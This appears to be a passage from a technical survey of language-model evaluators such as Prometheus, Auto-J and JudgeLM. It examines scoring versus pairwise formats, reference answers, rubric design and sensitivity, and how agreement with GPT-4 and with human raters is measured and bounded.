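Averaging several models can help even when they all learned the same task, because some of their errors cancel out. Kim and colleagues tested this by merging two Mistral models trained on the same format from different random seeds. Merging two scoring models gave a mean correlation of 0.517, compared with 0.539 for a single one. Merging two comparing models gave 72.2%, compared with 72.6% for a single one. Averaging alone therefore doesn't explain the gain.

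The two formats also came with different feedback. GPT-4-1106 wrote the pairwise feedback and also gave the reference scores, so the merged model could have improved simply by learning more of GPT-4-1106's judgments. But joint training used the same feedback and produced a model that scored worse, so the feedback alone wasn't enough to produce the gain.

With plain averaging, scoring was best when α, the scoring model's share of the weight, was 0.5, and comparing was best when it was 0.3. Kim and colleagues infer that learning to compare helps scoring more than learning to score helps comparing. They tested α on the same benchmarks they used for their results, so the best values could be different elsewhere. Their tentative explanation for merging is that the two tasks are similar enough to share a model but different enough to interfere during joint training.

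Merging narrows the accuracy gap between the two formats but doesn't close it. On Auto-J's test pairs, excluding those that people labeled ties, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 was right 75.1% of the time when it compared responses directly and 68.1% when it scored each one separately. The figures were 76.6% and 47.4% for Auto-J itself, and 83.1% and 54.3% for GPT-4-1106. Kim and colleagues tested five evaluators this way on three test sets, and direct comparison was more accurate in all 15 cases. Direct comparison is therefore the better choice for a user who has pairs to judge and an evaluator that can compare them.

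### Swapping the order

The swapped copies in Auto-J's training data keep position from predicting the winner. Li and colleagues found that Auto-J gave the same verdict in both orders for 83.4% of test pairs, compared with 85.9% for GPT-4 and 48.6% for Llama-2-13B-chat, the model Auto-J started from. Some of the improvement over Llama-2-13B-chat must come from learning to judge at all, but the researchers don't report results for a version trained without the swapped copies, which would show how much.

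Swapping is also useful after training. The user runs each pair in both orders, accepts the verdict if the same response wins twice, and otherwise records a tie or asks a person. This doubles the number of evaluator runs and still misses many errors. Auto-J's verdicts matched human verdicts in both orders on about 55% of pairs and changed with the order on about 17%. On the rest, more than a quarter of all pairs, it gave the same wrong verdict twice.

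### When scores and comparisons contradict each other

A judge may give response A a 4 and response B a 3, then choose B when comparing them directly. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Its conflict ratio is the share of pairs in which the scores and the comparison disagree, including cases where one gives a tie and the other a winner. The ratio was 23.3% for Llama-3.1-70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o.

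They also looked for contradictions among comparisons, such as loops (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) and cases where A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C don't tie. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 15.2% of groups of five responses contained a contradiction, compared with 54.7% with the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Most of the contradictions involved ties.

TrustJudge reduces both problems without further training by using the probabilities behind a verdict. For scoring, the judge uses a 100-point scale, and the final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. In the earlier example, this would separate the two responses whose most likely score was 4. For pairs, TrustJudge adds up the probabilities from the two orders. Suppose the judge gives A 50%, B 30% and a tie 20% in the first order, and A 35%, B 45% and a tie 20% in the second. The usual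 procedure records a tie because the two orders have different winners. TrustJudge picks A because the totals are 85 for A, 75 for B and 40 for a tie.

| Judge | Conflict ratio | Contradictions in groups of five | Exact match on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

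Consistency improved much more than accuracy did. Part of the improvement comes from how conflicts are defined. If two responses get the same absolute score but the pairwise comparison picks a winner, that counts as a conflict, and averaged scores rarely tie. Accuracy for the 70-billion-parameter model rose by only 1.2 points, so most of the contradictions disappeared without a wrong verdict becoming correct.

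A builder who copies the scoring formula as printed will get the wrong average, because the formula applies an exponential to each probability before averaging. On a scale from 1 to 100, a response with all its probability on 80 would come out at about 51. Dividing each score's probability by the total for all valid scores gives the intended average.

The method suits open evaluators, whose users can always read the probabilities. But Wang and colleagues tested general models, and the method is harder to apply to an evaluator that writes feedback first. Prometheus's feedback usually determines the score, so nearly all the probability may fall on one number. Users would probably have to sample several pieces of feedback and average the scores, which requires more calls.

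### What happens inside the model

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of five open models to find the cause of such contradictions. In one case, Gemma-3-12B gave two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake a similarity rating of 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

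The researchers traced which internal connections affected a model's answer when it gave a rating and when it gave a label such as "Yes" or "No". Both tasks used a set of components in the middle and later layers, which they call the latent evaluator. Other components, mostly near the output, mattered for only one format. On this account, the model forms one judgment, and the contradiction arises when it converts that judgment into a number or a word.

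To test whether the shared components carry the judgment, researchers recorded the components' activity while a model rated something highly, then inserted it while the same model was answering a question that would normally get a "No". If the components do carry the judgment, the answer should turn positive. In Qwen2.5-7B, it turned positive in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it did in 96.8% of cases on sentence similarity but only 5.3% on RewardBench, and in Llama-3.1-8B it seldom did on any task tested.

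Feldhus and colleagues think that in the failed cases the output stage did not accept the inserted activity. They acknowledge that the activity might instead have been specific to the rating format, in which case the models had no fully shared judgment to transfer. The evidence for a shared judgment is good for one model and mixed for the other four. The study compared ratings with labels, not with pairwise choices, and included no fine-tuned evaluators. A shared judgment with separate outputs would fit the success of merging in Prometheus 2, but nobody appears to have looked for one in that model.

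### Which format for which use

**Grading against a standard.** Absolute scoring is appropriate when a response has to meet a requirement by itself. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists rubric-based grading and educational feedback among the uses that need calibrated absolute judgments. A student who solved half of a problem should get half the marks, regardless of how the rest of the class did. The evaluator's scores should match a sample of hand-marked scores, not just correlate with them.

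Absolute scoring is the natural choice for tracking a system over time, as long as the evaluator, rubric and sampling settings stay fixed. If any of them has to change, rescoring a set of old responses will show how much the change shifts the scores.

Pairwise comparison can show whether a new version is better than the old one. The evaluator compares the two versions' responses in both orders, and a pair counts as a tie if the preferred response changes when the order is swapped. If this happens for most pairs, the versions are probably too close for this evaluator to separate, and the remaining wins deserve little weight.

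When picking the best of many responses, it takes fewer calls to score them all first and then compare only those at the top. If four of 16 responses share the highest score, comparing every pair among those four in both orders adds 12 calls to the 16 used for scoring. The total is 28, whereas comparing every pair among all 16 would take 240. Scores used as rewards in training also have ties, but there the number of calls limits how many comparisons are practical.

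The evaluator's training may determine which format to use. The original Prometheus should score each response separately, even when the task is to choose between them, and PandaLM should only compare. Auto-J and Prometheus 2 can do both, but Kim and colleagues warn that Prometheus 2 doesn't cover ten-point scales, checklists or ranking five responses at once. A user who needs one of those should use a general model or train another evaluator.

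## Supplying a rubric and a reference answer

Whichever format a user chooses, Prometheus works best with a rubric and a reference answer, which someone has to write. Kim and colleagues argued in 2023 that they are worth the effort. An evaluator that receives only an instruction and a response has to work out what matters for that instruction, and then what a good answer would be, before it can judge the response. A rubric provides the criteria, and a reference answer provides an example of a good answer.

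Suppose a user asks what 17 × 24 is, and a model answers 418. Without a reference answer, the evaluator has to do the multiplication. With a reference answer of 408, it only has to compare the two numbers. A small evaluator can therefore grade answers to questions that it couldn't answer itself.

### Removing the rubric or the reference

Kim and colleagues trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus without the rubric or without the reference. The table gives the correlation with GPT-4's scores.

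| Input | Feedback Bench, seen rubrics | Feedback Bench, unseen rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| No reference | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

On Feedback Bench, removing the reference answer hurt performance far more than removing the rubric. On Vicuna Bench, where the responses came from real models, removing either one hurt performance by almost the same amount.

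The large loss on Feedback Bench probably occurs because GPT-4 had the reference in its prompt when it wrote each response. A response meant to score 2 may therefore be a worsened version of the reference, and a student model can do well by measuring how much the response differs from it.

The Vicuna Bench result has a different problem, because GPT-4 wrote those references too and also gave the scores that Prometheus had to match, presumably with the same references in its prompt. If a reference contains an error, GPT-4 and Prometheus may both mark down a response that gets the point right, and their shared mistake raises the correlation. A version of Prometheus without the reference can't copy that mistake, so it looks worse than it is. Human scores are a better standard for comparing the two versions.

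### The reference against human scores

For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues measured correlation with human scores on FLASK and BiGGen Bench. BiGGen Bench has a separate criterion for each item and 2,840 human judgments. Each cell shows the correlation without a reference answer, then with one.

| Evaluator | BiGGen Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 0.305 → 0.310 | 0.331 → 0.374 |
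| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.425 → 0.545 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, untrained | 0.320 → 0.322 | 0.377 → 0.386 |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 0.424 → 0.472 | 0.411 → 0.555 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.554 → 0.599 | 0.616 → 0.679 |

The reference answer helped every evaluator, so its benefit doesn't come only from GPT-4 grading by its own answers. The reference answer helped the trained students much more than their base models. Kim and colleagues infer that training with references teaches a model to base its judgments on them.

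In the same results, the students' gains from evaluator training also depend on the reference. On FLASK, training raised the correlation of Mixtral, the larger student, by 0.169 when the trained and untrained versions both had a reference, but by only 0.034, about a fifth as much, when neither did. On BiGGen Bench, more than two-thirds of the gain remained without a reference. Users who can't supply references should therefore expect less from Prometheus 2 than its main results suggest, though it still beats its untrained base models without them.

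### Training for both cases

Every training example for Prometheus 2 included a reference, so removing the reference also makes the prompt unlike its training data. To separate this effect from the value of the reference itself, Zhu and colleagues trained small versions of JudgeLM on 3,500 examples, with or without references, and tested each version both ways. The table gives each version's agreement with GPT-4's verdicts.

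| Training examples | Tested without a reference | Tested with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| No references | 75.87% | 73.09% |
| All with references | 75.69% | 80.15% |
| References dropped at random | 76.86% | 80.35% |

When neither model was given references, the one trained with them performed almost as well as the one trained without them. Giving a reference to the model trained without them did more harm. Its agreement fell by 2.8 points, and the share of pairs in which it showed a bias towards the first response rose from 19.8% to 29.4%.

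Adding a reference also lowered existing evaluators' agreement on JudgeLM's test, from 74.9% to 72.9% for Auto-J and from 68.6% to 63.8% for PandaLM. Neither had trained with references. Some of these differences may come from the labels, because GPT-4 changed its scores on most examples when given a reference, so the correct answers may differ between the tests with and without references.

The remedy in the last row takes little extra work. Zhu and colleagues randomly replaced some training examples with versions that had no reference, using GPT-4's separate judgment for each version. The resulting model did slightly better, both with and without references, than models trained on only one kind of input. Mixed training is therefore a good choice for an evaluator whose users will sometimes lack references.

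References helped larger models less. In the full JudgeLM, which combines this method with swapping the order of responses, a reference raised agreement by 3.0 points at 7 billion parameters, 1.1 at 13 billion and 0.3 at 33 billion. This fits the idea that a reference supplies knowledge the evaluator lacks, since larger models usually know more.

### Wrong and weak references

Zhu and colleagues also show that changing the reference can change JudgeLM's preference. They present this as convenient, because a user can adapt the evaluator without retraining it. But an evaluator that follows a good reference will probably follow a bad one too. If the reference wrongly gives 17 × 24 as 418, the evaluator may reward a response with the same error and write confident feedback about its accuracy.

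*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes a system in which a strong model turns an exam into a rubric once, and cheaper models then grade the answers. With the rubric, small judges gave the same scores as expensive ones, and the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variance in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. Nearly all of the rubric's influence came from the official answer, so an error in that answer would affect every judge, and adding more judges wouldn't reveal it.

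A correct reference can still be too weak. A response that goes further than the reference differs from it much as an off-topic response does. This is a growing risk for anyone who uses references GPT-4 wrote in 2023 to judge models from 2026. Open-ended tasks have a similar problem even when the reference is excellent, because one good poem is a poor guide to what other good poems look like.

These experiments compare judging with and without a reference, but they don't measure the harm a bad reference does. A user can measure it by collecting 50 responses that the evaluator judges correctly, changing one important fact in each reference and running the evaluator again. If most verdicts change, the references need as much checking as the evaluator does. A second run, with decent references instead of excellent ones, would show whether the evaluator marks down responses for being better than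 the reference.

### Why Auto-J has no rubric in its input

Li and colleagues left the criteria out of Auto-J's input because models given the criteria tended to paraphrase them. Their technique is similar to context distillation, in which a model trains on outputs that were written with certain instructions in the prompt, but its own input omits those instructions. The model learns to act as if they were there. This suits Auto-J because each scenario has a fixed set of criteria, so the model can infer from a request for a travel plan that feasibility and logistics matter.

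The drawback is that a user can't change the criteria, for example to grade travel plans only for correct French.

It isn't clear why Prometheus could learn from rubrics in its input when the early versions of Auto-J could not. Prometheus had over 20 times as many training examples, and each of its rubrics has a single criterion. Auto-J's lists have many criteria, so a model can produce plausible feedback by rewording each item in turn. Prometheus could still repeat the rubric's wording in its feedback while basing the score on general quality.

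### Testing whether the evaluator uses the rubric

The ablation gives some reason to suspect this. On rubrics that Prometheus had seen in training, removing the rubric lowered the correlation by only 0.023. GPT-4 had written each instruction to suit its rubric, so a model can often guess the criterion from the instruction. Removing the rubric lowered the correlation more on unseen rubrics and Vicuna Bench, which shows that the rubric carries useful information. But in all of these tests each response is judged by one rubric, usually chosen to suit the task, so an evaluator that simply recognised good answers could still score well.

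A more direct test keeps the response fixed and changes the rubric. It has four steps:

1. Choose responses that people score very differently on two criteria, such as a technically exact explanation that no beginner could follow.
2. Score each response several times under the first rubric, because random sampling alone will change some scores.
3. Score the same responses under the second rubric, and under a paraphrase of the first.
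4. Count how many scores change in each case, and how many change in the direction people would expect.

Suppose 25% of scores change when the evaluator repeats the same judgment, 28% with the paraphrase and 32% with the new criterion. The evaluator is then mostly ignoring the rubric, although the 32% alone would make it seem responsive. If instead 70% change with the new criterion, mostly in the right direction, the evaluator is using the rubric.

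The reference answer has to change with the rubric. An answer that deserves a 5 for technical accuracy may deserve a 2 for simplicity, so keeping it as the reference for both would give the evaluator conflicting standards. Running the test once without a reference avoids this conflict, but Prometheus is less accurate without one.

Another version of the test inverts the rubric, so that the description for 5 becomes the description for 1 and so on. An evaluator that reads the descriptions should turn a score of *s* into 6 − *s*. A 2 should become a 4, but a 3 should stay the same, so responses that scored 3 are no use for this test. Kim and colleagues checked that the score descriptions in Prometheus's training data become steadily more positive from 1 to 5, so Prometheus was never trained on a rubric in which 1 is the best score. It could fail on inverted rubrics and still follow ordinary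 ones, so changing the criterion is the fairer test.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test of whether a judge changes its verdict when the criteria are reversed. The researchers had Mistral-7B reverse the meaning of each criterion for 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with criteria written by experts, and checked the reversals by hand. They left the conversations and responses unchanged. The judge changed its verdict as expected for only 16.8% of the responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama.

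These figures probably exaggerate the failure. If the original criterion is that the response advises seeing a doctor, the reverse could be that it advises against seeing one. A response that never mentions doctors fails both, so a judge should give the same verdict twice. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct for this reason. Even so, a judge that closely followed its criteria should have changed its verdict far more often, unless most responses failed both versions.

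### Wording and numbering

A good evaluator should also ignore changes to the rubric that don't affect its meaning. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) summarises earlier evidence that model judges often fail to do this. Small wording changes can alter their verdicts, and reordering the criteria can raise or lower their scores.

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) isolates the effect of the numbers by reversing the numbering of a rubric's levels while keeping each description the same, so that the best level might be 1 instead of 5. The researchers converted the resulting scores back to the original scale and compared them with scores from the ordinary rubric. A judge that relied only on the descriptions would agree with itself as well as it does on two identical runs. The researchers counted a drop in agreement of more than 0.02 as a violation,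 and no judge they tested was fully immune. GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop on three of the benchmarks. These judges seem to associate higher numbers with better quality to some extent, even when the rubric defines them the other way.

A user can avoid the numbering problem by always making 5 the best score. Wording is harder to control. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) proposes a procedure called RULERS, which fixes one interpretation of the rubric in advance, makes the judge support its decisions with evidence from the text, and adjusts the scores to match how people use the scale. RULERS agreed better with human scores in most settings tested, and rewording or reordering the criteria changed its scores less. Removing any of the three parts made the results worse. The judges were general models with no further training, so a fine-tuned evaluator might benefit less, particularly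 if it has learned to write its feedback in a fixed form.

### Rubrics written by a model

Writing a rubric for every question is slow, and several systems from 2026 train a model to write the rubrics. They differ mainly in the input given to that model.

*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write rubrics from the question alone. A much smaller judge, Qwen3-1.7B, used each rubric to score two responses, one from a later stage of training and one that was usually worse. The more the judge scored the better response above the other, the higher the rubric writer's reward. The judge never changed, so any improvement had to come from the rubrics.

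On RewardBench 2, where random choice gets about 25%, the small judge's accuracy was 26.2% with rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B, 36.6% with GPT-4.1's and 46.0% with EvoLM's. Even with EvoLM's rubrics, it was far less accurate than an ordinary reward model, which reached 86.4%. EvoLM's rubrics also raised the accuracy of a Qwen3-8B judge from 39.7% to 62.4%, but slightly lowered that of Mistral-7B. Policies trained with EvoLM's rubrics averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for those trained with GPT-4.1's.

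Training made the rubrics much more specific. The share of criteria that were only a label fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, and the share that included an expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For a problem about a shape with a perimeter of 48, the rubric gave most of the weight to whether the response found the correct maximum area of 144. In effect, the rubric writer solved the problem and put a reference answer in the rubric. This explains how a tiny judge could use the rubric, but it also means that the judge will apply any mistake the rubric writer makes.

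Liu and colleagues let the rubric writer in CDRRM see both responses. A large model made the writer's training data by analysing the strengths and flaws of the preferred and rejected responses, quoting evidence from each, and turning the differences into a few rules. The researchers kept a set of rules only if a judge using it chose the preferred response. With an untrained Qwen3-8B as the judge, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 76.4% without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics from a writer trained without the analysis step, and 85.8% with the full method.

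More rules did not necessarily make the judge more accurate. In an existing set of generated rubrics, most examples had at least seven rules, and randomly deleting some of them before training changed the judge's accuracy by no more than 0.42 points.

An example from CDRRM shows why it helps so much for the rubric writer to see the responses. The instruction asks for an executive summary of a company's website. One response is a short paragraph, and the other is a long, formatted report that breaks off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, the judge praises the long one as comprehensive. CDRRM's rubric requires a complete summary that isn't cut off mid-sentence and forbids headings and bullet points that the user didn't request, so the judge picks the short one. The verdict is reasonable, but few people would write these rules after reading only the instruction. The rubric writer had apparently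 identified the flaws already, and so had done much of the judging. Part of CDRRM's gain may therefore come from having a second model compare the responses.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, avoided this by having their system, ReVeR, write the rubric from the instruction alone and judge each response separately. Its rubrics contain hard rules, which a response either meets or doesn't, and principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. The judge can write and run short Python programs to check things like word limits, which language models often get wrong by reading. If *h* is the number of hard rules met and the principles have scores *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the total is

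*h* + (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / (101 × *n*).

The second part is always less than 1, so principle scores only affect the ranking among responses that meet the same number of hard rules. A response that meets three hard rules and scores 40 and 60 on two principles gets 3.50. A response that meets two hard rules and scores 100 on both principles gets 2.99.

ReVeR's teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also wrote its rubrics and judgments without access to the labels showing which response was preferred. Liu and Wang used the labels only afterwards, to discard pairs where the teacher's scores disagreed with the label. They kept 73% of 41,388 pairs. In about a fifth of all pairs, the teacher gave the higher score to the response labeled worse, so either its rubric missed something important or the label was wrong.

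ReVeR, using models with 4 billion parameters, was more accurate on average than pairwise rubric systems with 8 billion, with the clearest advantage on instruction-following tests. But when Liu and Wang trained the rubric writer further by rewarding rubrics that led to correct verdicts, its accuracy rose while its rubrics became less faithful to those of experts. A rule can identify the better of two responses without describing what the task requires. For example, a rule against bullet points leads to the correct verdict whenever only the worse response uses them.

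EvoLM's rubric writer had a similar reward, yet its rubrics reproduced experts' rankings of health answers better than GPT-4.1's rubrics did (58.4% of pairs against 52.5%). Matching experts' rankings is a less strict test than matching their criteria, and 58.4% is not far above chance. Someone who plans to show the rubric to users, or to keep it for years, should have an expert read it, even if the verdicts are accurate.

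### Turning a vague rubric into a usable one

Suppose a library wants Prometheus to grade a chatbot's replies to its readers. The first draft of the criterion is "Is the reply helpful, clear and friendly?", and its five levels run from "very poor" to "excellent". This rubric leaves most of the judgment to the evaluator, which has to determine what counts as helpful and how to score a friendly reply that is wrong.

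*GIM* (2026), a benchmark graded with rubrics, requires each rubric item to be clear, measurable and independent of the others, and to test only one thing. The library's draft tests three things, so the first step is to split it. Friendliness gets its own rubric and evaluator call. If replies must be under 100 words, ordinary code can check that. The remaining criterion becomes "Can the reader do what they asked about using only this reply?"

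| Score | First draft | Revised description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very poor | Doesn't address the request, or gives a step that won't work |
| 2 | Poor | Names a way to do it but gives no steps |
| 3 | Average | Gives steps but leaves out something the reader needs to complete them |
| 4 | Good | Gives everything needed in the usual case but leaves out an exception that could apply |
| 5 | Excellent | Gives everything needed, including any exception that could apply |

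A reader writes that a book is due tomorrow and they can't get to the library. The chatbot tells them to log in to the library's website and click "Renew" next to the book. Under the first draft of the rubric, one person might call this reply good because it is short and correct, while another might call it poor because many readers won't know how to log in. Under the revised rubric, it gets a 3 because it doesn't mention the card number and PIN needed to log in.

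The reference answer should meet the description for 5. It would give the login details and tell the reader to phone the desk if someone else has reserved the book, because it then can't be renewed online. A librarian should check the answer against the current rules. But the rubric doesn't require the website, so a reply that explains how to renew by phone can also get a 5. Liu and Wang apply the same standard to ReVeR's criteria, which should allow for good responses that differ in substance. Prometheus might mark the phone reply down for not matching the reference, so its score for that reply is worth checking.

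Before relying on the rubric, the library could ask two staff members to score 20 replies with it, then rewrite any description they interpret differently. It could then run Prometheus on the same replies twice, once with this rubric and once with the one for friendliness. If a curt but complete reply gets the same score under both rubrics, and so does a warm but useless one, rewriting the rubric won't help and the library needs a different evaluator.

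## Measuring agreement with the teacher and with people

The best-known agreement figure for an open evaluator is Prometheus's correlation of 0.897 with human scores. On the same items, GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.882 and GPT-3.5-Turbo 0.392. Kim and colleagues report these correlations in the abstract of their 2023 paper and describe Prometheus as on a par with GPT-4.

### Behind the 0.897

The test had 45 items, each with its own rubric, chosen at random from Feedback Bench, Vicuna Bench and MT Bench. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that would fit the data) runs from 0.82 to 0.94 for Prometheus and from 0.79 to 0.93 for GPT-4. Prometheus was clearly better than GPT-3.5-Turbo on these items, but 45 items are too few to tell whether it is better or worse than GPT-4.

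The researchers left out all coding and mathematics items, acknowledging that GPT-4 is hard to beat there. An example from their paper suggests how much this omission matters. A C++ program is supposed to count how often one word occurs in a file, but it overwrites that word with each new word it reads, so it counts every word. GPT-4 found the bug, but Prometheus called the program correct, efficient and well documented, and gave it a 5.

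The models' scores might also have influenced the human scores. The annotators' page asked for a score first and showed feedback from two models, including their scores, further down. The researchers told the annotators to answer in order, but an annotator could scroll down and see the models' scores first. The effect was probably small, because GPT-3.5-Turbo's feedback appeared in the same way and its scores still had a correlation of only 0.392 with the human scores.

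A correlation also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. Suppose an evaluator's errors have a variance of 0.5 on a five-point scale. If people's scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5, their variance is 2 and the correlation is √(2/2.5) = 0.89. If the evaluator makes the same errors on responses that people score evenly from 3 to 5, the variance of people's scores is 0.67 and the correlation falls to √(0.67/1.17) = 0.76. Some of the 45 items came from Feedback Bench, where GPT-4 wrote responses for every score from 1 to 5, so a high correlation was easier to reach there than on answers from similar chatbots. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that real judges, including versions of Prometheus, also correlated significantly less with human ratings when responses were similar in quality.

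### Why a student can beat its teacher

On the whole of Feedback Bench, Prometheus leads GPT-4 by 0.86 to 0.74. This is probably because each label is the score that GPT-4 wrote the response to match, and Prometheus was trained on text written the same way.

Results from other models support this explanation. Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4-1106 correlated with the Feedback Bench labels at 0.753 and Claude 3 Opus at 0.788. Models trained on this kind of data reached between 0.85 and 0.90, and even the small DeBERTa classifier of Huang and colleagues got above 0.81. DeBERTa probably beat Claude 3 Opus because it had learned to recognise text written to match a set score, not because it judges answers better.

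Randomness in GPT-4's scoring explains only part of the gap. On three other test sets, its scores from separate runs correlated with each other at 0.835 to 0.952. If its scores on Feedback Bench are about as repeatable, correcting for the randomness raises GPT-4's correlation from 0.743 to between 0.76 and 0.81 (0.743 divided by the square root of each value), still below Prometheus's 0.86.

### CriticGen's 0.956

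*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher correlation. Its evaluator, built on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, reached 0.956, compared with 0.921 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 also produced the reference scores, rating each answer from 0 to 5 on one criterion. The researchers kept an example only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro independently gave the same score.

Unlike the Feedback Bench labels, these scores were given by GPT-5 after it read each answer, so the student's lead needs a different explanation, most likely that GPT-5 doesn't always give the same answer the same score. The filter kept only scores on which three models agreed. The student learned that consensus, while a new run of GPT-5 sometimes gives a different score. The filter also removed answers on which the three models disagreed, presumably the harder ones, from both the training and test sets.

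The 0.956 figure doesn't draw on any human scores. The human raters in the study compared CriticGen's rubrics with a fixed checklist and did not check its scores. The gain from training almost disappears outside CriticGen's own data. For the version built on Qwen2.5-7B, training raised the correlation from 0.636 to 0.952 on the researchers' test set, but only from 0.752 to 0.756 on Feedback Bench. CriticGen also writes its score before its reasons, so the reasons can't have improved the score.

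### From agreement with GPT-4 to agreement with people

Kim and colleagues had both human and GPT-4-1106 scores on FLASK, so we can directly compare Prometheus 2's agreement with each.

| Evaluator | Correlation with GPT-4-1106 | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-J (13B) | 0.430 | 0.473 |
| Prometheus (13B) | 0.462 | 0.449 |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 0.659 | 0.555 |
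| Claude 3 Opus | 0.736 | 0.573 |
| GPT-4-1106 | | 0.679 |

The larger Prometheus 2 closed nearly half the gap between the first Prometheus and GPT-4 in agreement with people. But models that agree more with GPT-4 don't reliably agree more with people. The first Prometheus agrees with GPT-4 more than Auto-J does, but agrees with people less. Claude 3 Opus agrees with GPT-4 much more than Prometheus 2 does, but its agreement with people is only 0.018 higher.

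Many teams measure only the first column, because GPT-4's scores are cheaper than people's. Suppose a team knows that its student correlates with GPT-4 at *a* = 0.659 and that GPT-4 correlates with people at *b* = 0.679. The student's correlation with people can then be anywhere in the range

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) = 0.447 ± 0.552,

which is from −0.10 to 1.00. The reason is easier to see with angles, because a correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of scores (after subtracting each list's average). The student's scores are 49° from GPT-4's, and GPT-4's are 47° from people's. If the student departs from GPT-4 in the direction of the human scores, it ends up only about 2° from them. If it departs in the opposite direction, it is 96° away and the correlation is slightly negative.

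The student would have to correlate with GPT-4 at 0.975 to guarantee a correlation of even 0.5 with people. On FLASK, an earlier version of GPT-4 correlated with itself at only 0.835 between runs, so any student is unlikely to reach 0.975.

A real student is unlikely to be at either extreme. If its departures from GPT-4 had nothing to do with human opinion, its correlation with people would be 0.447, the middle of the range. Prometheus 2 reached 0.555. The partial correlation measures what is left of the relation between the student's scores and people's after accounting for GPT-4's:

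(0.555 − 0.447) / 0.552 = 0.19.

So Prometheus 2 is a little better than a noisy copy of GPT-4. It may have averaged out some of GPT-4's randomness by learning from many examples. But its scores add little to GPT-4's. The best weighted average of the two would correlate with human scores at about 0.69, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4 alone. Controlling for Prometheus 2's scores instead leaves a partial correlation of 0.50 between GPT-4's scores and people's, so GPT-4's scores still contain a good deal of information about human scores that Prometheus 2's don't.

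The student's scores also correlate with GPT-4's after controlling for human scores, with a partial correlation of 0.46. This is poor evidence that the student inherited GPT-4's scoring preferences, because the same calculation gives 0.58 for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, and Claude was not trained on the Prometheus data. Errors in the human scores also raise both figures.

### How well people agree with one another

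The human scores for FLASK came from ten labellers, with three scoring each item. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *FLASK*, measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.488. If alpha is roughly the share of one labeller's variance that reflects a common opinion, even a perfect evaluator would correlate with a single labeller at only √0.488 = 0.70. Averaging *k* labellers raises that share ρ to

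*k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ),

which is 0.74 for three labellers. The highest possible correlation with their average is then √0.74 = 0.86. The GPT-4 version that Ye and colleagues used correlated with people at 0.732, above the limit for a single labeller, so 0.86 is probably the right limit for their comparison.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) sets the ceiling for a model judge too low by treating agreement between human raters as the practical limit. Its three raters' scores correlated with one another at an average of 0.387 for image generation, 0.280 for writing outreach messages and 0.226 for making up acronyms, and a model judge correlated with their consensus about as well. But a consensus is more reliable than a single rater. By the formula above, a perfect judge could reach about 0.81, 0.73 and 0.68 on the three tasks, well above the raters' correlations with one another.

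### Ties, order and near misses

The rule for counting agreement can change a result more than switching to a better evaluator would. Auto-J has three very different rates of agreement with people on the same 1,392 test pairs, depending on the rule. People judged 373 of those pairs to be ties.

| Counting rule | Auto-J | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Ties kept, and the verdict must match people's in both orders | 55.0% | 11% |
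| Ties kept, with each response scored separately and equal scores counted as a tie | 43.5% | 33% |
| Ties dropped, direct comparison | 76.6% | 50% |

The first figure is from Li and colleagues, whose paper also gives it as 54.8%, and the other two are from Kim and colleagues. None is wrong, but they measure different things. The third figure is the right one for judging how often Auto-J picks the better of two unequal responses, but it doesn't show how well Auto-J recognizes equally good responses, because the test leaves out every such pair.

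Changing how agreement is measured can reverse the ranking of two evaluators. With ties kept and responses scored separately, Llama-2-Chat-70B agreed with people on 53.4% of the pairs and GPT-4-1106 on 52.8%. With ties dropped and responses compared directly, Llama's agreement was 50.6%, about chance, and GPT-4's was 83.1%. An evaluator that never declares a tie, such as Prometheus 2 in pairwise comparison, can't score above 73.2% on this test if ties are kept.

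For scores, the main choice is how to count near misses. *AHELM* (2025), a benchmark for models that process audio, compared GPT-4o's scores with human ones on 197 samples. They were identical in 50.8% of cases and within one point in 83.8%. The higher figure partly reflects the looser standard, since two people scoring at random on a five-point scale would be within one point of each other 52% of the time.

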